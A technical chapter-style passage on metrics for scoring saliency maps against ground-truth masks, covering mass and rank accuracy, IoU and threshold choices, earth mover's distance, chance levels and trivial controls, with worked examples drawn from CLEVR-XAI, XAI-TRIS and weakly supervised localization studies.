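A few very high values can determine the score. Suppose a saliency map assigns 1 to all 428 pixels of an average-sized CLEVR-XAI mask, 50 to ten pixels outside it, and 0 everywhere else. The mass accuracy is 428/928, or 0.46, while the rank accuracy is 418/428, or 0.98. An extreme value inside the mask can also inflate the score. If it exceeds the sum of all the other pixels, the score is above 0.5, however poor the rest of the map is.

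Geiger and colleagues limit the effect of stray peaks by capping each map at its 99.9th percentile. Their images have 512 by 512 pixels, so the cap lowers the highest 262 or so values to the same level. It would also flatten correct evidence that covered fewer pixels than that.

Faint values cause the opposite problem, because there can be so many of them. Suppose a map has the value 1 throughout the mask and a constant value r everywhere else. With a for the mask fraction, the mass accuracy is

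a / (a + (1 − a) r)

If a mask covers 1 per cent of the image, with every pixel inside it at the peak value and every pixel outside at 2 per cent of the peak, the fraction of the map's total inside the mask is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0198) = 0.34. About two thirds of the total lies in a background that would look blank on a screen, although the map is perfect by every order-based score. Even a background at just over 1 per cent of the peak would contain half the total. Squaring the values first would raise the score from 0.34 to 0.96.

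Background lowers the score much more when the mask is small. With the same background at 2 per cent, the score would be 0.11 on the smallest mask for simple questions in CLEVR-XAI, 0.57 on the average one and 0.88 on the largest. Raatikainen and Rahtu's results show a similar pattern on photographs. For Grad-CAM on ResNet50, a common convolutional network, the weighting game gives 30.5 per cent over all objects but 11.9 per cent for objects that cover less than a tenth of the image. Some of this drop would occur even if the maps for small objects were just as good.

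Whether the low localization score is unfair depends on the attribution method. The values from Integrated Gradients add up to the difference between the class score for the image and the class score for the baseline, and LRP likewise divides up the class score. Suppose such a method returns the map with the 1 per cent mask on an image of 100 by 100 pixels. The background's 9,900 pixels then hold 198 units and the mask holds 100, so the low localization score is right because the method attributes about twice as much to the background as to the mask. The sum of a gradient's values has no such meaning, so this argument does not justify a low score for a gradient map.

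The ratio also doesn't show how large the map's total is, which matters when that total is close to zero. Bin Zaqy and Bent ran a control version of Grad-CAM that should highlight only the irrelevant right half, so its attribution mass ratio should have been 0, but it was 0.092. On 46 of the 500 images, setting negative values to zero had erased the whole right half, leaving only rounding errors on the left. Those 46 images scored 1 and the rest scored practically 0, so the average was 46/500, or 0.092. An entirely blank map would give 0/0, so a benchmark needs a rule for such maps before averaging scores.

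### Why mass scores vary more between images

Arras and colleagues found that mass accuracy generally varies more from question to question than rank accuracy does. The table gives the standard deviations for simple questions, first with the target object as the mask, then with all objects.

| Method | Target: mass | Target: rank | All objects: mass | All objects: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
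| Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| VarGrad | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Gradient | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Their explanation is that, as with the ten stray pixels, a few very high values outside the mask barely affect the ranking but can take a large share of the mass. The gradient's figures fit this. Its scores have a standard deviation of 0.35, higher than the 0.29 expected if they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so many of its maps must score close to 0 or 1.

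The exceptions are simpler to explain because their scores are near the top or bottom of the range. With all objects as the mask, LRP and Integrated Gradients average 0.96 and 0.97 on mass accuracy, which leaves their scores little room to vary. Grad-CAM averages only 0.09 because its grid is so coarse that most of its mass falls outside a small target even when the right cell is highlighted.

Mask size probably contributes to the spread too, since faint noise lowers mass accuracy far more for a small mask than for a large one. But it cannot be the whole cause. When Arras and colleagues kept only targets of more than 1,000 pixels, the gradient's mean mass accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.82, but its standard deviation was still 0.25, compared with 0.12 for rank accuracy. For LRP, mass accuracy had the smaller standard deviation, at 0.09 compared with 0.11 for rank accuracy.

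Some of the variation comes from the network rather than the maps. On questions the network answered with probability above 0.99999, LRP's mean mass accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.90 and its standard deviation fell from 0.17 to 0.09. Arras and colleagues suggest that a less confident network may rely on several objects, in which case a correct map would also be spread across them.

The wider spread makes small benchmarks less precise. To estimate the gradient's average mass accuracy with the same standard error as its average rank accuracy, a benchmark needs nearly four times as many images.

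## How closely does the map match the mask's shape and place?

Mass accuracy doesn't penalize a map for leaving parts of the mask blank. Overlap scores penalize both these blanks and spillover. They compare two sets of pixels, so a thresholding rule must first reduce the map to a set S of high-valued pixels. M is still the mask, with K pixels.

- **Precision** is |S ∩ M| / |S|, the share of kept pixels that lie in the mask. Spillover lowers it.
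- **Recall** is |S ∩ M| / |M|, the share of mask pixels that the map keeps. Blanks lower it.
- **Intersection over union (IoU)** is |S ∩ M| / |S ∪ M|, the overlap divided by the area that either set covers. Both errors lower it.
- **F1**, also known as the Dice coefficient, is 2|S ∩ M| / (|S| + |M|), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

F1, also called Dice, and IoU carry the same information about a single image, since IoU = F1 / (2 − F1). F1 is higher than IoU except at 0 and 1, where they are equal, so one paper's F1 is not directly comparable with another's IoU.

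Here are the three small maps with every pixel kept that reaches half of its map's maximum.

| Map | Pixels kept | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Q | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| R | 16 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Map P keeps only its peak, so it covers one of the four mask pixels. Map R keeps all four and the ring of twelve around them. Both have an IoU of 0.25, although P misses most of the mask and R extends beyond it. Only precision and recall distinguish these errors. Map Q has a much higher IoU than either, even though the pointing game scores it as a miss.

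Precision is also called IoR, for intersection over the detected (or salient) region. Preechakul, Sriswasdi and colleagues (2020), in *High Resolution Weakly Supervised Localization Architectures for Medical Images*, used it on chest X-rays with boxes around the abnormalities. They scaled each map to run from 0 to 1, kept the pixels above 0.5, and counted a success if either IoR or IoU exceeded a cut-off such as 0.25. Because S is part of the union, IoU can never be larger than IoR, so the test depends on precision alone. A map whose only kept pixel is inside the box passes. Preechakul and colleagues put more weight on whether the highest pixel falls in the box, because that result does not depend on a threshold.

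### Where to cut the map

The half-maximum rule is one of several ways to set the threshold, and the choice can change the IoU a lot. In map R, the ring is at 0.8 of the maximum, so the IoU is 4/16 for any threshold up to 0.8, which includes the ring, and 4/4 for any higher threshold.

| Map | IoU at 0.5 of maximum | At 0.82 | At 0.9 | K highest pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
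| Q | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| R | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Changing only the threshold changes how the maps rank. Map Q ranks first at half the maximum, and R ranks first at 0.82. At 0.9, Q ranks last because only its stray pixel remains above the threshold.

A threshold set as a fraction of the maximum also depends on one pixel. If map R had a single stray pixel at 20, half the maximum would be 10, only the stray pixel would pass the threshold, and the IoU would be 0. Bae et al. (2020), in *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, propose basing the threshold on a percentile instead. A few extreme pixels change a percentile much less than they change the maximum.

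Papers also differ on what "a fraction of the maximum" means. Some divide the map by its maximum. Others subtract the minimum and divide by the range, so the values run from 0 to 1 (min-max normalization). For a map whose values run from 2 to 10, a threshold of one half means 5 under the first convention and 6 under the second.

Keeping a fixed share of the pixels, such as the top 25 per cent, avoids these problems but suits only masks of one size, as does top-k intersection with a fixed k. If the share kept is q and the mask covers a smaller fraction a of the image, the IoU cannot exceed a/q. At q = 0.25, a perfect map in CLEVR-XAI could reach an IoU of only 0.10 on the average mask for simple questions, 0.01 on the smallest and 0.50 on the largest.

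### When the map keeps as many pixels as the mask has

A third rule keeps the K highest pixels, so that S and M are equally large. The resulting IoU follows directly from rank accuracy. Write r for rank accuracy. Then:

1. The overlap |S ∩ M| is rK, by the definition of r.
2. The union |S ∪ M| is |S| + |M| − |S ∩ M| = K + K − rK = (2 − r)K.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives IoU = r / (2 − r).

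The IoU rises with r because its numerator grows and its denominator shrinks. The two scores therefore rank maps identically on any one image, and reporting both adds nothing. Precision, recall and F1 all equal r here because the two sets have the same size.

Mean rank accuracy and mean IoU over several images can still rank methods differently, because the formula gives extra weight to high values of r. A method that is excellent on some images can therefore have a higher mean IoU than one that is mediocre on all of them, even if its mean rank accuracy is lower. Suppose one attribution method has a rank accuracy of 0.5 on each of two images, and another has 0.9 on the first and 0 on the second. The first method has the higher mean rank accuracy (0.50 against 0.45), but the second has the higher mean IoU (0.41 against 0.33).

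### Choosing the threshold after seeing the answers

The remaining rule tries every threshold and keeps the one with the best score over the whole dataset. If P, Q and R are one method's maps for three images, the mean IoU is 0.43 at half the maximum, 0.68 at 0.82 and 0.42 at 0.9, so the method gets 0.68. Choosing the threshold this way requires the masks, which someone using the method in practice would not have. But it prevents a method from losing merely because a threshold chosen for another method suits it badly.

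The rule comes from weakly supervised object localization, where researchers train a network on image labels alone, then use its maps to draw boxes around objects. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) examined five methods reported to improve on CAM. In published results on a standard set of bird photographs, the share of images with both the right label and a good enough box had risen from 49.4 to 62.3 per cent.

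The usual threshold was 0.2 of the maximum, but one team used 0.15, another ran a grid search, and a third chose its threshold by "observing a few qualitative results". Some papers described one normalization while their code used a different one.

Most of the newer methods tried to make maps cover more of the object. Hide-and-Seek, for example, hides random patches of the training images so that the network cannot rely on one part. In a photograph of a duck, CAM's map peaks on the face, while the Hide-and-Seek map spreads over the body. At a fixed threshold, the flatter map gives a larger box, which often fits better. A lower threshold also enlarges CAM's box, and when each map had its own best threshold, the boxes fit about equally well.

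Choe and colleagues then retested CAM and five newer methods on three sets of photographs and three networks, with the best threshold for each method and the same number of annotated images for tuning. CAM averaged 63.8, and the best of the newer methods, Hide-and-Seek, averaged 0.2 points more. Besides thresholds, the earlier gains came from differences in training settings and in the amount of box annotation used for tuning, and from a score that mixed classification with localization. The experiment does not show how much each contributed.

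MaxBoxAcc scores the match between predicted and true boxes. An image counts as a hit if the IoU between the two boxes is at least 0.5, and the score is the share of hits at the map threshold that gives the most hits. If we measure IoU on pixels instead of boxes, one of our three maps is a hit at a threshold of half the maximum and two are hits at 0.82 of the maximum, so the score would be 0.67.

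MaxBoxAcc uses two thresholds, one on the map and one on the IoU. *MinMaxCAM* (2021), which adopted the metric, calls it threshold-free, but this is right only in the sense that the map threshold is not fixed in advance. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) criticizes the IoU threshold. A box with an IoU of 0.51 counts as much as one with 0.99, so MaxBoxAcc runs well above the mean IoU. One published result on the bird photographs is 98.45 per cent, which makes the dataset look solved when the boxes may still fit loosely. The paper advises reporting mean IoU as well.

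*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, the longer journal version by Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), averages the hit rate over IoU cut-offs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which makes the score depend less on any single cut-off. It also shows that changing the normalization alone can reorder methods. CAM beat CutMix (which trains on images with patches pasted in from other images) by 0.5 points on average with min-max normalization, but CutMix beat CAM by 0.2 with division by the maximum. Both gaps are too small to justify choosing either method.

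Where pixel masks are available, Choe and colleagues prefer average precision to IoU. Their version pools the pixels of many images before sorting them, unlike the per-image version described earlier, so values must be comparable across images. Suppose the background has a value of 0.6 in one map and part of the mask has a value of 0.5 in another. Each map may separate mask from background perfectly, but no single threshold does so for both, and the pooled score falls below 1.

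They also used this score to test attribution methods on photographs with outlined objects, after blurring the maps heavily. CAM reached 60.5, Integrated Gradients 57.5, the plain gradient 54.8, Guided Backprop 54.2 and SmoothGrad 44.4. The score is higher for maps that cover the whole object, which is the aim of weakly supervised localization but not of a saliency map. The warning about thresholds also applies to planted benchmarks. Gradient maps tend to have a few sharp peaks while Grad-CAM maps are smooth, so comparing them at half the maximum partly measures how their values are distributed.

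### Boxes around planted triggers

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, applied IoU to planted evidence. Like Yang and colleagues, they trained networks to give a chosen label whenever a trigger appeared in the image. For half of their 36 networks, the trigger was a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, placed either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. They ran seven attribution methods on 100 ImageNet pictures stamped with the trigger.

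To turn a map into a region, Lin and colleagues ran the Canny edge detector on it and drew the smallest rectangle around all the edges. They then computed the IoU between this rectangle and the trigger's box. The procedure has no explicit cut at a fraction of the maximum, but one stray mark can greatly enlarge the rectangle. If the stray pixel in map Q is three rows below and three columns to the right of the mask's nearest corner pixel, a rectangle around all five bright pixels covers 25 pixels, and the IoU drops from 0.80 to 4/25, or 0.16. They acknowledge that a single rectangle cannot handle several triggers at once.

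A rectangle of the wrong size can have a low IoU even when it contains the whole trigger, so two measures of recovery supplement IoU. Both first replace the pixels inside the rectangle with those of the original, unstamped picture. The recovering rate is the share of pictures that the network then labels correctly again. The recovering difference is the number of pixels that still differ from the original, divided by the number of non-zero pixels in the original.

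The recovering rate can differ sharply from IoU. On ResNet50 with a 20-pixel trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM had the lowest IoU of the seven methods, 0.16, and the highest recovering rate, 1.00. If the rectangle contains the entire trigger, an IoU of 0.16 means its area is 400/0.16 = 2,500 pixels, equal to a square with sides of 50. So Grad-CAM located the trigger but marked much too large an area, as one would expect from a coarse grid. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backprop map, had the highest IoU, 0.62, but recovered only 82 per cent of the pictures.

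LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on partly blanked copies of the image, shows the same pattern. For corner triggers that differed in shape, its IoU was 0.17 or 0.18 and its recovering rate was 1.00 on all three network types.

The recovery measures have the opposite weakness. A rectangle around the whole picture restores the original completely, so the recovering difference is 0 and the recovering rate is as high as the network's accuracy allows. Much like recall, the recovering difference counts the trigger pixels that the rectangle missed but not the extra pixels it covered. When IoU is low, a recovering difference of 0 means that the rectangle was too large, and a high one means that it missed part of the trigger.

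The recovering rate also depends on how sensitive the network is to any trigger pixels that remain. In one AlexNet example, the rectangle matched the trigger almost perfectly, but the few leftover trigger pixels were enough to keep the wrong label, so this failure is only weak evidence against the map.

### Earth mover's distance

Every overlap score treats a pixel just outside the mask the same as one at the far edge of the image. The earth mover's distance accounts for how far away the misplaced values are. It is the least work needed to move the map's values into the shape of the mask, where work is the amount moved times the distance.

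In XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues take the map's absolute values and scale the map and the mask to the same total. With a total of 1, each mask pixel needs 1/K. A transport plan says how much mass f_ij moves from pixel i of the map to pixel j of the mask, and d_ij is the straight-line distance between them in pixels. The work is the sum of f_ij × d_ij over all pairs, and the earth mover's distance W is the work of the cheapest plan. The published score is

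1 − W / D

where D is the largest distance between any two pixels, from one corner of the image to the opposite one. On a 64 by 64 image, D is 63√2, or 89.1 pixels. No threshold enters anywhere. A score of 1 means, as Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, put it, that the map covers the mask "perfectly and evenly". XAI-TRIS labels this score EMD, although higher is better, while other papers use EMD for the distance itself, for which lower is better.

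If a map has the mask's shape and even values but is displaced, W equals the displacement. For example, the thin T from the moved-and-rotated task of XAI-TRIS has a bar 12 pixels wide and 4 high, with a 4 by 4 stem below its middle, making 64 pixels if we ignore the blurred edges. If the map shows this T some pixels too far to the right, moving every unit of mass left by that amount restores the mask. No plan can move the mass a shorter distance on average, because the map's centre of mass has to travel that far.

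| Displacement | Rank accuracy | IoU, K pixels kept | Mass accuracy | Earth mover's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 pixels | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 4 pixels | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 12 pixels | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| 40 pixels | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |

A shift of 4 pixels reduces IoU by two thirds but the earth mover's score by less than a twentieth. From 12 pixels on, the overlap scores are all 0, whether the map narrowly misses the mask or is on the other side of the image. The zeros for rank accuracy and IoU depend on keeping the map's K bright pixels, which are the ones kept because all other pixels are 0.

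A near miss deserves credit when the area next to the evidence is empty background, because a shift of a few pixels probably comes from the attribution method's coarse grid, and a user would still look in the right place. But the credit is misleading when the shift puts the map on another object. In a CLEVR-XAI scene, a map with exactly the target's outline but placed on a similar object 20 pixels away would still score 0.89.

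Scores also tend to be high because D is so large. When a small mask lies in the centre of the image, no mass can be farther from it than about half of D, so even the worst possible map scores about 0.5. On our 10 by 10 image, D is 12.7. If the mask is central and the stray pixels of P and Q lie about five pixels from it, the scores are about 0.90 for P, 0.91 for Q and 0.94 for R. Rank accuracy puts the maps in the same order, but these scores span only 0.04, so a small difference in score can separate very different maps.

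Mask pixels that the map leaves blank lower the score, though less than they lower an overlap score. If a map has only one bright pixel, inside the 2 by 2 mask, a quarter of its mass must move to each of the other three mask pixels. Two are 1 pixel away and the third is √2 away, so W is 0.85 and the score is 0.93. A map that marks only the ring around the mask has a W of 1.14 and a lower score of 0.91. Clark and colleagues report the same pattern for a tetromino. A map of part of the shape scored better than a map of its outline, which had the lowest score of the four imperfect maps they tried.

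The earth mover's score penalizes a map more for leaving part of the mask blank when that part is far from the highlighted part. In the linear task of XAI-TRIS, the mask includes both the T and the L, but the network in the earlier example checks only the T. If a map is even over the T and zero elsewhere, half its mass must move to the L to match the mask. If the two shapes are 40 pixels apart, W is about 20 and the score is about 0.78, while mass accuracy is 1.00 and IoU is 0.50. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the earth mover's score still penalizes a map somewhat when the model uses only part of the evidence, and this limitation matters most when the unused part is far away.

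Faint noise also affects the earth mover's distance. In *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) compared 13 attribution methods on images with shapes planted over textures. They used both the earth mover's distance and a score called MIN, which scales the map and the ground truth to a total of 1, then sums the smaller of the two values at each pixel. For a plain mask, MIN equals mass accuracy with each mask pixel's contribution capped at 1/K. The cap lowers map P's score from 0.87 to 0.25 but leaves Q and R at 0.77 and 0.29. MIN thus penalizes both blank areas inside the mask and saliency outside it without needing a threshold, but it gives no credit for saliency that falls just outside the mask.

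On a background of bright stripes, Guided Backprop ranked first of the 13 methods by earth mover's distance and seventh by MIN. Grad-CAM ranked sixth by earth mover's distance and second by MIN. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that backpropagation methods leave many small values in the background, which lower MIN but don't affect the earth mover's distance.

If both totals are equal, every unit of background mass still has to travel, so "ignores" is too strong. In the earlier 100 by 100 map, the mask covers 1 per cent of the area and two thirds of the map's mass is in a faint background. With the mask in the centre, the background mass travels 35 pixels on average, so W is 23 and the XAI-TRIS score is 0.83, while MIN, like mass accuracy, is 0.34. Noise close to the mask would lower the earth mover's score much less, and the same amount of noise in a far corner would lower it more.

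## What would an uninformative map score?

To interpret a score, we need the chance level, which is the average score that a map with no information about the model or the mask would get on the same images. A completely even map, for example, scores the same whatever the model. On a 64 by 64 image, its earth mover's score is about 0.73 if the mask is a few pixels at the centre and about 0.45 if those pixels are in a corner. In both cases, its ROC area is 0.5 and its mass accuracy is close to 0.

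### Chance levels

In a map of pure noise, each value is equally likely to fall on any pixel. For most metrics, the chance level then follows from a, the fraction of the image that the mask covers.

- In the pointing game, the highest pixel could be anywhere, so it lies in the mask with probability a.
- For rank accuracy, the K highest pixels are a random sample of the image. On average, a share a of any random sample lies in the mask.
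- For mass accuracy, every pixel holds the same share of the map's total on average, 1/N. The K mask pixels together hold K/N, which is a. This is true whatever distribution the noise comes from.
- For the ROC area, a mask pixel outranks an outside pixel half the time, so the chance level is 0.5 for any mask.
- For average precision, the chance level is about a, because that is the average precision at any rank. It is slightly higher because the score reads precision only at mask pixels, and each of these counts itself as a success. The excess is negligible on large images, but on our 10 by 10 example the chance level is 0.08, twice a.
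- For IoU, suppose the threshold keeps a share b of the pixels. The overlap is then about abN pixels and the union about (a + b − ab)N, so the chance level is about ab/(a + b − ab).

For the simple questions in CLEVR-XAI, these come to:

| Score | Chance level | Average mask (a = 0.026) | Largest mask (a = 0.125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing, rank accuracy, mass accuracy | a | 0.026 | 0.125 |
| ROC area | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
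| Average precision | about a | 0.027 | 0.125 |
| IoU, K pixels kept | a/(2 − a) | 0.013 | 0.066 |
| IoU, top quarter kept | 0.25a/(0.25 + 0.75a) | 0.024 | 0.091 |

The chance level of IoU rises with b, the fraction of pixels the threshold keeps, and reaches a, the fraction the mask covers, when the threshold keeps the whole image. If a benchmark picks the best threshold after seeing the masks, even a noise map can therefore get an IoU of at least a, because one option is to keep every pixel.

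Chance levels are averages over many maps. A single noise map scores close to the average, with a standard deviation in rank accuracy of only 0.008 on the average CLEVR-XAI mask. Real saliency maps are smoother, so they tend to cover much of the mask or miss it altogether. Grad-CAM's rank accuracy in CLEVR-XAI has a mean of 0.17 but a median of 0.01, so on about half of the questions it did no better than noise. A smooth map that beats the chance level on one image may have done so by luck.

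### How a tolerance raises chance

Take a 20 by 20 patch in a 224 by 224 image, with the pointing game's usual margin of 15 pixels:

1. The patch covers 400 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.8 per cent.
2. The margin adds a strip of 20 by 15 pixels along each side, 1,200 pixels in all.
3. It also adds a quarter of a disc of radius 15 at each corner, about 707 pixels in all.
4. The total is 2,307 pixels, or 4.6 per cent.

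The margin has raised the chance level almost sixfold. For a 60 by 60 patch, the same margin only about doubles the chance level, from 7.2 to 15.8 per cent, because a fixed margin enlarges small targets proportionally more. On the 64 by 64 images of XAI-TRIS, the thin T covers 1.6 per cent of the image, but a 15-pixel margin expands the target area to about 32 per cent when the T is near the middle. A method that hits a third of the time there may be producing maps unrelated to the model.

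### Large masks in CLEVR-XAI

Every method that Arras and colleagues tested scored higher on targets of more than 1,000 pixels (a mask fraction of at least 0.061), but by very different amounts.

| Method | Mass, all targets | Mass, large targets | Rank, all targets | Rank, large targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
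| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

The same benchmark built with larger objects would have produced a different ranking. On mass accuracy, the plain gradient scores well below Integrated Gradients across all targets but slightly above it on larger ones. On rank accuracy, the gradient stays behind Integrated Gradients on larger targets, but Grad-CAM, which scores only half as much as the gradient across all targets, catches up with it.

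The higher chance level explains little of this, since it rises by at most 0.10 while the gradient's mass accuracy rises by 0.33. Faint background values probably matter more. If we model the gradient's average map as one uniform value inside the mask and another outside it, a mass accuracy of 0.49 implies that the outside value is about 2.8 per cent of the inside value. At the same ratio, mass accuracy would be 0.70 for a mask of 1,000 pixels and higher for larger masks.

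The same calculation predicts a score of at least 0.86 for Integrated Gradients, but the actual score was 0.80. A likely reason is that most of the method's misplaced mass lies on other objects, while the calculation assumes that it is spread evenly over the background.

These scenes are easier as well as having larger targets. The cut-off removes every small object, and Arras and colleagues also meant it to remove large objects that others partly hide. They offer the result as evidence that scores depend on the difficulty of the question. Another of their results suggests that difficulty matters less than size for the gradient. When they kept only the questions that the network answered with near certainty, the gradient's mass accuracy rose only from 0.49 to 0.51, and that of Integrated Gradients from 0.71 to 0.75. But confidence is an imperfect measure of difficulty. A cleaner test would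 render each scene twice, changing only the target's size.

### Maps that ignore the model

Noise is a weak baseline if the masks tend to be in predictable places, because a trivial control can score far above it. A trivial control is a map made without using the model, such as a blob at the centre of the image.

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, tested how well boxes drawn from saliency maps matched the objects in ImageNet photographs. For comparison, they included a centred box that covered half of every image. It failed on 46.3 per cent of the photographs, whereas CAM failed on 48.1 per cent and LRP on 57.8 per cent. Six other methods beat the box. A box around the whole photograph succeeded 40 per cent of the time, because so many ImageNet objects fill more than half of the frame.

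The centre keeps some advantage even when the evidence is planted at random positions, because a patch that must fit inside the image can cover a central pixel in many positions but a corner pixel in only one. A 60 by 60 patch in a 224 by 224 image has 165 × 165 possible positions, and 60 × 60 of them cover the central pixel. A map that always points to the centre is therefore right 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 7.2 per cent for a map of random noise.

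In XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues used four controls: uniform noise, two edge filters (Sobel and Laplace) and the image itself with negative values set to zero. They report that popular attribution methods often did not significantly outperform the noise and the edge filters. An edge filter is a natural control because the planted shapes can have visible outlines.

The linear task allows an even stronger control because its two-shape mask is identical in every image. Someone who had seen one mask could submit it as the map for every image and get perfect rank accuracy, mass accuracy and IoU without looking at the network or the image. Good scores on this task show that a method puts its values in the right place, but not that it adapts to the image.

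CLEVR-XAI is less vulnerable to uninformative maps because the target changes with the question. Its results tables have no trivial controls, but we can estimate one from the mask sizes. Suppose a map marks every object equally and leaves the background blank. Simple image processing could roughly produce such a map, since the objects sit on a plain grey surface. The target averages 428 pixels and all objects together average 2,654, so the map's mass accuracy would be about 0.16. Grad-CAM's 0.09 is more than three times the chance level for noise but lower than the score of this map, which ignores the question.

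Random choice can be a stronger baseline than always choosing the centre. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) scored attribution methods on instructional videos in which annotators had marked when a step begins and ends. A control that always chose the middle of the video was right only 7.3 per cent of the time, while one that chose frames at random was right 50.3 per cent of the time for the smallest of three networks. Integrated Gradients placed 50.0 per cent of its mass inside the step, which might seem a good score if the random control had not placed 50.1 per cent there.

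Their results also let us check the IoU formula. They kept the top quarter of the frames, so b = 0.25, and the steps seem to cover about half of a video on average, so a = 0.5. The formula gives 0.20, and the random control scored between 0.17 and 0.18. We would expect a slightly lower score when steps vary in length.

### An edge filter against fifteen attribution methods

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that estimates whether a product-review photograph is AI-generated. Its localization test uses 368 photographs that AI tools had edited in one region. The tool inserted an object in 183 of them and repainted an area in the other 185. The mask is the region the tool was told to change.

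They compared fifteen attribution methods with three controls (noise, a centred blob and a Sobel edge filter) on a sample of 200 of these photographs. The table shows the controls and some of the methods. Occlusion blurs one patch of the image at a time and records how far the network's score falls. The region ensemble, their own method, combines three maps over groups of similar neighbouring pixels.

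| Map | Pointing game | Mass accuracy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge filter (control) | 0.650 | 0.252 | 0.380 |
| Centred blob (control) | 0.560 | 0.216 | 0.462 |
| Noise (control) | 0.075 | 0.168 | 0.170 |
| Occlusion | 0.605 | 0.287 | 0.256 |
| Region ensemble | 0.440 | 0.226 | 0.466 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.170 | 0.207 | 0.180 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.112 |

The edge filter scored highest in the pointing game, occlusion had the highest mass accuracy, and the region ensemble matched the centred blob on average precision. RISE, which averages random masks according to the network's output, scored 0.800 in the pointing game, but only 5 of its 200 maps had any positive values to score. The edge filter's lead over occlusion is nine photographs, too few to call it better. But the filter, which doesn't use the network, took 0.3 seconds per map, while occlusion took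 about 45.

The noise control's pointing-game score of 0.075 looks too low. Its mass accuracy implies an average mask fraction of about 0.17, so it should also score about 0.17 in the pointing game. Kuturin and colleagues generated the noise with a fixed random seed. If that produced the same map for every photograph, the peak was always in the same spot, perhaps one that edits seldom cover. Integrated Gradients scores 0.170, which is what random pointing should get, even though it is more than twice the noise control's score. Computing the chance level from the mask fraction a, or averaging the scores of many noise maps, would avoid the problem.

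The value of a also depends on the area over which we compute it. The network receives only a central square of each photograph. When Kuturin and colleagues first scored maps over the whole frame, noise had a mass accuracy of 0.124 on the full set of 368. Scoring inside the square raised it to 0.172, because the edits take up more of the square than of the frame.

These results do not establish that the attribution methods are worse than an edge filter at explaining this network. The network flagged only 75 of the 200 edited photographs as AI-generated. It may not have used the edit in the other 125, and if it didn't, a map that put its values elsewhere would be right. Many edits also spilled outside their masks. In the median photograph with an inserted object, 34.5 per cent of the changed area was outside the region the tool was told to change.

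A separate test supports this. Blurring the regions that occlusion highlighted changed the network's output clearly more than blurring random regions did, but neither the centre nor the edge control was clearly better than random. The test favours occlusion, which is itself built on blurring, but the result suggests that the edge filter finds edits without finding what the network responds to.

The centred blob's success depended on the size of the edit. Kuturin and colleagues compared the blob with the region ensemble on all 368 photographs, using an earlier version of the network.

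| Edit's share of the frame | Photographs | Centred blob's lead in average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 4 | 0.025 |
| 1 to 5% | 101 | −0.098 |
| 5 to 15% | 165 | 0.031 |
| 15 to 35% | 82 | 0.072 |
| Over 35% | 16 | 0.160 |

The blob beats the ensemble on large edits simply because a large edit has to cover the centre, or nearly so. For edits of 1 to 5 per cent, the blob scored clearly lower than the ensemble. The leads in the first and third rows are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Pooled over all sizes, the two maps look about equal, which hides the ensemble's advantage on small edits and its disadvantage on large ones. The later network showed the same pattern for small edits and for the largest ones.

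### Correcting for mask size

The simplest correction is to divide the score by its chance level. Kohlbrenner and colleagues do this in the weighted version of attribution localization, which is mass accuracy divided by a. A score of 1 then means the map does no better than noise. But the maximum is 1/a, which in CLEVR-XAI ranges from 8 for the largest mask to 410 for the smallest.

Averages of this ratio therefore depend mostly on the smallest masks. In a test set with nine of the largest masks and one of the smallest, a method that is perfect on the small mask and scores 0 on the other nine averages 41. A method that does the reverse averages 7.

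The other common correction subtracts the chance level and rescales. With s for the score and π for its chance level, the adjusted score is

(s − π) / (1 − π)

The adjusted score is 0 at chance, 1 for a perfect map and negative below chance. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (Han and Kim, 2026) takes the adjustment from the adjusted Rand index, a measure of how well two groupings of the same items agree. It makes different metrics more comparable. Map P from our small example has a ROC area of 0.61 and a rank accuracy of 0.25, but their adjusted values are 0.23 and 0.22.

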